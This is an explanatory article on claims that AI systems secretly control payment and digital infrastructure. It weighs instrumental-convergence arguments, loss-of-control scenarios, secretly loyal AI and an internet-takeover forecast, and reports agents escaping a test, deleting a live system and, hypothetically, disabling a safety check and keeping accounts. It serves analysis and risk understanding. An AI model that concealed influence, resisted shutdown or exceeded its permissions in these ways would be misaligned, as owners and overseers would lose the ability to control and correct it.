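# Fears that AI systems secretly control financial or digital infrastructure, and why such claims are hard to test

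## What is being claimed

On 16 November 2026 the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert suspected "SI" (super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) was behind a run of outages that had grounded flights and delayed bank payments. Outlook India reported that he offered no technical evidence. Two weeks later, a contractor to the aviation authority attributed the grounding to incompatible network routers, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos* (2026).

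The remark touches on a larger fear that a capable AI system could use markets, computer networks or software to extend its influence over the systems people depend on without anyone noticing. But "AI was behind it" can mean at least five different things, which vary greatly in how alarming they are and how they could be checked.

1. Software failure: an AI tool malfunctioned, or code that an AI tool wrote contained a mistake, and a system went down.
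2. Attack with AI: a person used AI to break into a system or disrupt it.
3. Overstepping: an AI agent (a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software, accounts or other tools) took steps that nobody had authorised.
4. Kept resources: an agent gained money, computing power or access, and held on to it beyond its task.
5. Hidden control: an agent, or a group of agents, has lasting influence over a system that its owners have not granted and do not know about, and that people cannot readily take back.

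In one variant of the hidden-control claim, a few people in a company or government secretly hold control and exercise it through AI agents that follow their instructions. Writers on AI risk discuss this variant under "concentration of power", where a small group uses AI to gain outsized control. They discuss the version without such people under "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The two can occur together. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, notes that someone could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

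Overstepping, kept resources and hidden control are cumulative claims, each adding something to the one before. Software failure and attack are separate, because a bank can suffer either without any agent having acted on its own account. All five compete with explanations that involve no AI. The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin’s Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* reproduces a post in which Ted Lieu, a congressman with a computer science degree, said the November outages might have been caused by AI, ordinary software bugs or old equipment.

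### What an agent is

A chatbot produces text for a person to read. With an agent, a program around the model treats some of the text as requests and carries them out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop between the program and the model. The program gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model writes a structured request, such as one for the balance of a particular account. The program executes the request and returns the result, which the model uses in writing its next request. With suitable tools, an agent can book flights, make payments, or write and deploy software (The Indian Express, 2026).

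Banks used automated software long before AI agents existed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes the two by how their actions are determined. Conventional software follows rules written beforehand, while an agent's actions depend on choices the model makes as it runs, so nobody can list in advance every step it will take. This is the main reason to use an agent, since it can handle obstacles its makers never thought of, but it also makes overstepping a distinct kind of failure. When a payroll script has a bug, a programmer can find and read the line responsible, whereas an agent may do the wrong thing even if every line of the program around it works as intended.

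### Infrastructure, and how agents come to have access to it

Infrastructure means the shared systems that others depend on. Financial infrastructure includes the payment networks that carry money between banks and the exchanges where people trade. Digital infrastructure includes cloud computing (computers that firms rent in another company's data centre), software repositories (stores of code that other programs draw on) and telecommunications. A fault in one shop's till affects only that shop, but a fault in the payment network can disrupt every shop that relies on it.

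People give agents access to such systems, so the agents do not have to break in. An agent gets an account and a credential, which is a password, key or digital token that the service accepts as proof of identity. The account's permissions determine what its holder may do, such as read a balance, release a payment or change a setting. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. An agent with a valid token can pass the identity check and still lack authority if nobody entitled to delegate the action has done so.

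Overstepping is hard to define because the person who asked for the task, the company that set up the agent, the agent itself and the service that receives its request may all be separate parties. A customer may ask for something the company forbids. The company may also give its agent broader access than the customer has, so that she can obtain through the agent what she could not obtain herself. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. "Nobody authorised it" therefore has to mean that no one with the right to authorise the step did so, and checking this requires working out who had that right.

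AI agents are quickly gaining more ways to reach financial and digital infrastructure. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, which includes only public collections built on one common standard for connecting models to tools. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, describes payment networks and technology providers introducing systems that let agents start transactions and execute payments. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, discusses agents that find products, negotiate the purchase and pay on a user's behalf.

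Some of these designs tightly restrict the agent. Fintech News Singapore, summarising a note from the International Monetary Fund, describes cryptographically verifiable mandates that set the scope and limits of what an agent may do, and payment tokens that let an agent pay without seeing the underlying credentials. The note itself, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), treats agentic systems as still emerging. Work on payments between banks looks more tentative. Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, ran experiments to test whether a general-purpose model could help manage a bank's cash in the kind of system banks use to settle payments with one another.

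How much harm an agent could do depends on where people put it. Bengio and colleagues list three factors: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the agent has to the outside world, and what its permissions allow. A customer-service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to do harm than an agent with access to a cloud platform. By itself, an agent's presence in a payment system is evidence of a business decision. It is evidence of something worse only if the agent's access or actions go beyond what people granted.

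### What the records hold

Anyone who wants to know whether that has happened will start with two kinds of record, logs and transcripts. A log is a computer system's running list of what happened on it. A transcript is the stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did during a run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical log entry for one agent handing work to another: the time, the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation used, the outcome, and a reference number that ties the entry to the larger job. Banks also keep payment ledgers and, if they are careful, a history of which program versions went into service, when, and who approved them. A log usually lacks the reason for an action, but the transcript contains the instruction the agent received and the steps that led from it to the action.

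The bank often holds the log, while the firm that runs the agent holds the transcript. The two records can also be hard to match. A request may pass through several systems, and *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the later ones cannot identify who originally made it, so the bank's log may record an intermediate gateway but not the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging the whole chain and giving each running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, because otherwise nobody can tell which of several identical copies made an entry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the aim as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation.

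That is still an aim. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US standards institute NIST asked industry how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions back to a human approval. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference programme for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a talk by one of the draft's co-authors.

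### One failed payment system, read five ways

Suppose that a bank's payment system stops at two in the morning and 60,000 salary payments do not go out. The bank's programmers use an AI coding tool. The bank also has an agent that watches the queue of payments overnight and may hold or re-route them within set limits. By six the engineers have the system running again, and by seven customers are complaining. (The bank is invented.)

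The story can be read as an ordinary software failure. The evening before the system halts, a programmer accepts an update from the coding tool that mishandles the last day of the month. The fault goes away when the engineers remove the update.

If this was an attack, a criminal used an AI model to write a message that tricked an employee into giving up a password, then brought the system down to hide a theft. The AI would be a tool, and the one to look for would be the person who used it.

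In the overstepping interpretation, the bank's own agent was assigned to clear the queue before morning, but a safety check was slowing the queue. The agent was still doing its job, in a sense, when it turned off the check and the system crashed. Its account was technically able to turn off the check, but nobody had given it permission to do so.

If this is a case of kept resources, the agent opened a second account while working and rented cloud computers at the bank's expense. Both are still active a week after the task ended, and the outage was a side effect.

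According to the hidden-control explanation of the outage, an AI agent, or several working together, has for months been able to decide which of the bank's payments go through. It does this through accounts that staff mistake for routine maintenance programs. When an engineer closes one of these accounts, another restores the access. In the version of the claim that involves people, three managers at the firm that supplied the software arranged this and give the orders.

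Customers experience the same thing in all five stories, and the log begins with the same line, "system halted, 2.00 a.m." Both would also be the same if a disk had filled up.

### Why hidden control needs more evidence

To show that a software failure caused the outage, the engineers have to find one defect and demonstrate that it stops the system. They can often do this by rerunning the update on a test machine and watching it fail. Such defects are common, with or without AI, so people need little persuading that one occurred.

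Showing hidden control requires several findings. Even if the bank has established that its agent overstepped, it must also show that the agent kept some access afterwards, that this access gives real influence over payments, that the bank's owners do not know about the access, and that staff cannot readily withdraw it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these four findings has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, which is a generous assumption. The chance that all four are true is then one in sixteen. The evidence must also cover a period of time, because influence that ends when someone restarts the machine is not lasting control.

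The outage itself is weak evidence that an AI secretly controls the payment system. An agent whose influence depended on going unnoticed would have good reason to keep payments running, because a failure brings in engineers. A bad update would be more likely to cause an outage than a competent controller trying to stay hidden.

Even so, people regularly offer evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. The theory that Mullin passed on was about software failure, in which programs that write and repair their own code set off changes in older systems that cannot keep up. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, observed that it sounded closer to the companies' mundane explanations than to a rogue superintelligence. But the headline on the same article described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue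 AI".

The word "rogue" makes overstepping and hidden control easy to confuse, because it fits both equally well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a serious case of overstepping. The Indian Express doubted that "rogue" was the right word, since agents can take unintended routes to an assigned goal without malice or an independent decision to attack. The episode is evidence about what agents can do, and so about whether hidden control is feasible, but no agent held lasting control over anything.

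Reassurances can also be unclear about which claim they address. Mullin said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages were not a cyberattack, but he did not explain the figure, according to IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026). Taken at face value, his certainty counts against an attack with AI. It counts much less against an AI agent using an account that the bank gave it, because there would be no break-in to find. Mullin used the figure to support the AI explanation, but it doesn't, because old equipment and ordinary bugs could still explain the outages. If engineers confirm that a router fault caused an outage, that outage is no longer evidence of hidden control. This doesn't prove that no such control exists anywhere, but anyone who still believes in it needs other evidence.

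## The theoretical argument that a capable AI would seek resources and control

People worried about hidden control by AI long before the outages of November 2026, and before anyone had built an AI agent of the present kind. They relied mostly on an argument about what a capable system would have reason to do, whatever its makers had built it for. Different authors supplied different parts. Applied to financial and digital infrastructure, the argument has five premises:

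1. The system pursues goals that extend over a long period.
2. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with most goals.
3. People might interfere, so it helps to avoid their interference, and concealment is one way to do that.
4. The system is able to get these things.
5. Safeguards do not stop it.

Anyone who accepts all five for a particular system should expect it to gain influence that nobody granted, and to keep quiet about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a leading version of the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes it as ending with AI systems disempowering all of humanity by 2070. An agent that secretly decided which payments a bank sends out would fall far short of that, so the case for hidden control can rely on weaker premises.

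### Why very different goals would lead to the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. More computing power would improve its game, so it also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. Nobody programmed these tendencies into the robot. Omohundro called them "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

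The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. He argued that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to fill out a tax return, for example, but doing so averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals.

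Bostrom thought that even a very modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that wanted to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to check its count again and again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would keep checking if doing so had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

The argument depends on the AI's circumstances. Bostrom accepted that agents may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if they have no easy way to do so, or if they compete with others of similar power. His strongest claims concern a single superintelligence with no rivals. An AI in a payment network would face many rivals, including other banks and the engineers who monitor the network.

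The argument also depends on the premise about long-term goals more than it seems to. Bostrom's reason for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. If the only goal of the overnight agent at the invented bank is to clear tonight's queue, it has no reason to rent cloud computers for next week.

Omohundro expected capable systems to end up with clear and consistent goals, because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, paying for each leg and ending up no better off. He argued that a system able to improve itself would remove such preferences and come to behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximises expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents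 pursue power by default?*, adopts the same assumption for his mathematics but is sceptical of this argument for it. Consistency alone would not be enough to make a system seek resources and control, since a perfectly consistent agent can have goals that end at a fixed time.

### Hiding, and having the means

Omohundro's robot resists openly, which would be a poor plan for an agent weaker than the people around it. Holden Karnofsky describes a more patient approach in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines AI systems that mostly behave well, because this leads people to run more of them, while they wait for a moment when they could win. In the meantime they might arrange what he calls "fakery", in which a company's servers appear to be running its business but are doing something else.

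An agent could also avoid interference without concealment, by making itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Bostrom allowed that promoting human welfare might sometimes be the best way for an agent to achieve its own goals, but he warned that the agent would stop behaving well as soon as something else worked better.

Cold Takes summarises Bostrom's later list of "cognitive superpowers". A superintelligent system could do research on better AI, hack into software across the world, manipulate people, generate great wealth quickly and develop advanced weapons. It could also plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. Hidden control depends most on this planning ability, because a system that broke into a bank without foreseeing the audit would soon be discovered.

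Karnofsky thinks AI systems would need none of these superhuman abilities to take control, because there could be so many of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates, from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that whoever trained the first system with human-level skills could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and grow to billions. By the time people tried to unplug them, the copies might have recruited human allies to rent servers in the allies' names.

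The essay deliberately leaves out motive. Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then asks who would win. His arithmetic therefore supports only the premise about ability. The essay also describes copies that a company runs on its own computers and pays for, so the company would know they existed, even if it misunderstood what they were doing. To act as one hidden power, the copies would have to coordinate without anyone noticing their messages. Researchers can measure whether present-day agents can spread, break into computer systems or earn enough money to cover their running costs.

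### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave part of the argument a mathematical form. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a numerical score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions so as to collect as much reward as possible over time.

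In a very small example world, an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it is shut down permanently. If it goes right, it can choose between two states, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers. The three final states (off, A and B) carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but it is not yet decided which state gets which reward, so there are six possible assignments.

| Reward for "off" | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best branch |
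|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four cases out of six because the right-hand branch has more states where the highest reward could fall. The set-up doesn't give the agent any preference for staying on. With ten states on the right, going left would be best in only one case in eleven.

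Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and relabelling the states would turn its options on the left into part of its options on the right. Then, under some conditions on the layout, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour going right as favour going left, whatever the starting rewards.

They also define power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

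POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other state and stay there, the current state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3.

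The same reasoning applies to larger worlds. In the video game Pac-Man, hitting a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it best in the long run to avoid dying immediately, even though few resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal policies would tend to avoid shutdown in many such worlds, much like Omohundro's chess robot.

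The proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues note that policies learned in complex environments are rarely optimal, so the theorem does not directly apply to trained AI models. They only conjecture that such policies would accumulate resources at the expense of others. The phrase "most reward functions" also refers to a count of possible functions, and developers do not choose among these at random. The finished model may also pursue something different from what developers rewarded during training. The theorem therefore gives no probability that a particular bank's agent will resist being switched off.

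### What the critics dispute

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) attacks the counting itself with an example called Dreamland. It replaces the switched-off state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would then favour entering that network. In the small world above, replacing "off" with ten sheep-counting states would make the left-hand branch best in ten cases out of twelve.

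A sophisticated agent might see that all ten states are much the same, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Or it might really go in, in which case developers have an easy way to keep it out of trouble. This objection is strong because it shows how much the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world. It doesn't change the fact that an agent can do nothing more for its goal once it is off, though no theorem is needed to show that.

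The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would do if its basic desires were picked at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only a few general tendencies: such an agent would favour keeping its options open, preserving its present desires, and leaving less of the future to chance. Acquiring power was not among them. Gallow also argued that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options, since it could leave fewer others to interact with.

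Thorstad's more recent paper concerns a gap in Bostrom's definition, which moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

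Secretly controlling a payment system does not require such extreme ambition, so that part of Thorstad's case does not apply. His comparison with bank robbery is still relevant, because an agent that secretly keeps access to a bank's payments is doing something quite similar. Whether an agent would do this depends on whether it has anything that works like Thorstad's scruples.

Those who expect AI systems to seek control reply that training may fail to give a system the goals its developers intended. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In an example that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not the wider world. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when it was placed somewhere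 with plenty of keys.

Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a good answer in a conversation is weak evidence of good conduct during a long task. The OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 ran on much newer models, which could presumably have explained why they should not break into a company.

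Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He too considers agents with randomly chosen goals, and finds that power, suitably defined, is useful for most of them. But it is often impossible to rank options by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a million pounds is better for some purposes, and access to a bank's ledger is better for others. Control over everything would include both, so an agent that could gain it would have reason to do so for almost any goal. The argument therefore predicts most about an agent close to absolute power, and little about one with a much smaller opportunity, such as keeping a spare bank account. Tarsney also leaves open how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of AI agents.

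### When people hand over the keys

So far the argument has assumed that an AI system would have to take what people refuse to give. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), an AI could spread through power grids and financial systems by itself, but people could also put it there deliberately and lose control afterwards. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about the second possibility. MIRI wants developers to stop before their systems become too powerful to control, though the essay is part of a series in which each piece represents only its author's views.

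The essay's argument starts from the fact that AI systems save money. In 2016 Google used one to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40 per cent. Companies take the best system they can afford and connect it to whatever it can improve, so a system powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy.

Competition then discourages supervision. Suppose two investment firms have equally good trading systems, but one studies every recommendation before acting and the other follows them all without checking. If the systems trade better than people, the firm that checks nothing will make far more trades and far more money. The example leaves out what happens when the system is wrong, in which case the same firm would make bad trades just as quickly.

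MIRI also argues that by the time anyone wanted to remove the AI systems, too many people would depend on them. It cites a precedent from 1931, when the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. Switching off AI throughout the economy would be harder, because people would first have to agree that there was a threat.

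Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a much slower handover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. They expect adoption to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power, because people can limit what even a very capable system controls.

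Slow adoption currently seems to describe payments better, since mandates there are narrow and experiments are cautious. Software is closer to MIRI's picture, since developers publish new agent tools by the thousand. The two are hard to separate, though, because banks run on software. A bank may refuse to let an AI agent release payments but still let an AI coding tool write the program that releases them.

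If MIRI is right, a search for secret accounts could miss the danger, because the system's access would appear in contracts, invoices and lists of permissions, and only its purposes would be unknown.

### From argument to evidence

The argument that a capable AI would seek resources and control gives the owners of infrastructure a good reason to check their systems, but it is not evidence that an AI has taken anything. It also suggests some signs to look for, including accounts that outlast the task they served, computers that nobody ordered, and payments that cannot be traced to a person or authorised program.

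The argument that a capable AI would seek resources and control does not show whether any existing system has done so. Omohundro's reasoning was as good in 2008 as it is now, but no AI system at that time could have taken over a payment network. Finding out whether that has changed requires examining particular systems to establish what goals they pursue, what they can do and which safeguards surround them.

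## How the scenarios are framed: loss of control and concentrated power

Writers on AI risk have turned the theoretical argument into scenarios for how AI might come to control things that people depend on. In some, an AI system ends up in charge, in others a few people do, and in one nobody does. The scenarios also differ in whether control changes hands suddenly and whether anyone could see it happening.

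| Scenario | Who ends up in control | Sudden? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes and gathers resources | The agent | Possibly | Yes, at least at first |
| An agent inside an institution outgrows its role | In practice, the agent | No | Its access is on record, but staff may not notice its influence |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | No | No |
| AI-enabled coup | One person or a small group | Yes, after long preparation | Often, until the seizure |
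| A swarm of agents takes over the internet | The swarm | Yes | No, because the damage would be obvious |

### What counts as losing control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed definitions of loss of control for *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement. In the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, control is lost only when people have no clear path to regaining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a much broader definition, which includes an AI system altering safety constraints without authorisation.

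In the overstepping version of the invented bank story, the overnight agent turned off a safety check. That was a loss of control on a plain reading of the Senate bill, but not under the Singapore definition, because the engineers had the system running again by six. People can therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control. Stix and colleagues worry that loose definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over small events and make others sceptical of the larger danger.

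One framework distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. It plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, but less economic damage than the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

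This scale works better for disasters than for hidden control. Stix and colleagues use economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, but an agent that quietly decided which payments a bank sent might do little economic damage for years. It would appear on the chart near a minor deviation until it used its influence. The axes run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, so the distance between two scenarios isn't meaningful. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain.

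The playbook is more useful on what makes loss of control possible. It separates what an AI system can do and tends to do (its capabilities and propensities) from the circumstances in which people use it. Researchers understand capabilities and propensities poorly, so Stix and colleagues concentrate on the circumstances, which they divide into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is the system's job and the setting where it does that job. Affordances are the things the system can reach, such as a bank's payment queue, and permissions limit what it may do with them. A bank can restrict both without knowing what goals its agent has.

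Stix and colleagues expect that commercial and strategic pressure will lead people to grant AI systems more access and ability. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for a society in which AI systems have, or could get, enough of both to cause loss of control. After that, it would take only a trigger, which might be an AI system with the wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction, so giving AI systems the right goals would not remove the danger.

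### Control that nobody seizes

In *Signals in the Noise*, a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) compare two threats. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires resources by itself, which they think current systems cannot yet fully do. In the second, "institutional compromise", an agent that an institution has properly deployed goes beyond its intended role. They consider the second threat more urgent because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires.

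Loss of control can happen through the behaviour of staff as much as the behaviour of the AI agent. As an agent proves useful, people check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Suppose that in January a bank's agent recommends which payments to hold, and a clerk reviews each one. By June the clerk approves the whole list without reading it, and by December the bank has moved her to another department. The agent has never broken a rule, but it now decides which payments to hold.

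Bollinger and colleagues give a less gradual example. By their account, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was supposed to fix a routine bug in December 2025 but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. That is good evidence of overstepping, but the outage was hard to miss, so we learn little from it about influence that grows unnoticed. In June 2026, the researchers acknowledged that they could not test their framework on real cases of loss of control because nobody had confirmed any.

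Jan Kulveit and co-authors described a similar process for society as a whole in 2025 and named it gradual disempowerment. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University summarise the idea in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025): AI systems outperform people in one role after another, so the economy, culture and government rely less on human contributions. That reliance helps keep institutions responsive to people. A bank that needs clerks, for instance, has to consider what they will refuse to do.

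Gradual disempowerment requires no sudden advance in AI and no hostile system. The MIRI essay also describes people handing control to an AI system, but there the danger is that the system turns out to have its own goals. In gradual disempowerment, every system might do exactly what its owner bought it to do, so an investigator would find no intruder. A more useful test would be whether a bank could still run its payments for a week with its AI agent switched off.

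### When a few people hold control through AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is about people using AI to seize power. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. Forethought argues that AI much more advanced than today's could remove this check, and identifies three risk factors.

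One scenario of concentrated power is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader. For example, a head of state might insist that military robots obey him, without anyone having settled what they should do when his orders conflict with the law. Another is exclusive access, in which a few executives or officials control the only AI systems with superhuman skill at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and could use them against everyone else.

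The remaining risk factor, secret loyalty, is the most relevant to hidden control. A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users or the public but works for a hidden master. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company might spread such a loyalty without anyone else knowing. He replaces employees with AI systems that obey him, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation designs the one after it, and so on, until the company sells a secretly loyal system to the army.

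Forethought's scenario is about armies, but a secret loyalty could get into a bank's software the same way, through the AI coding tool its programmers use. Part of the idea has some experimental support, since researchers have built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. The rest depends on future AI abilities and on tests and audits failing at each stage. Forethought expects careful testing before any military use, but thinks a company far ahead of its overseers might still get a secret loyalty past them.

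Some people in the AI industry take the general concern seriously. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He cited their data centres, expertise and possible influence over millions of users, and admitted that this was awkward for someone in his position to say.

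From the outside, a secretly loyal AI could be very hard to distinguish from one acting for itself. Suppose the invented bank discovers the self-restoring accounts from the hidden-control story. Three managers at the software supplier may have arranged them, or the AI may be pursuing a goal of its own. The accounts would look the same either way, because access and secrecy help with almost any goal.

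Looking for orders may not help either. A human accomplice needs instructions, which can leave messages behind, but developers can train an AI system to be loyal to them and never contact it again. Payments that favoured the three managers would be a clue, though an AI acting for itself might also pay people whose help it needed. The managers' testimony would be weak evidence, since anyone caught running such a scheme would have a good reason to say the AI had gone rogue. The most useful evidence would be the training data, the training code and the company's internal records, which outsiders rarely see.

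Forethought notes that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to them. Such a coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

The best-known recent scenario comes from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which he argued for slower AI development. He extrapolated from the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He wrote that a swarm with similar faults but greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

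A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under common control, which criminals use to send spam or flood websites with traffic. Amodei presented the forecast as a worry about what a swarm could do, rather than predicting what one would do. Six to twelve months after the essay is March to September 2027.

Very large botnets already exist. In 2025 Google told a US court that one had grown from 74,000 Android TV devices to more than 10 million in two years, according to *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025). A botnet can also do wide damage by hitting one important company. In 2016 the Mirai botnet disrupted Dyn, a firm that helped direct internet traffic, cutting many users off from Amazon, PayPal and Twitter, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. People ran both botnets, and neither came close to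 controlling the internet.

Some security specialists think AI could make this kind of attack much worse. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security firm Doppel, said that swarms of AI agents could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*).

In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said an AI system could move to rented computers outside its developer's control. There it would either pay its own bills or run at the expense of people who don't know it is there. This scenario is closer to hidden control than Amodei's botnet, which would attract attention as soon as it did serious damage.

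Critics of the forecast mostly dispute the word "entire". Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that there is "no central switch to flip", because the internet consists of many networks with different equipment and operating systems. A swarm would also need a great deal of computing power to run its AI models, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that this gives defenders a "leash" they have never had on a botnet. Companies that sell access to models can cut a swarm off, and anyone using a free model still has to find computers to run it on.

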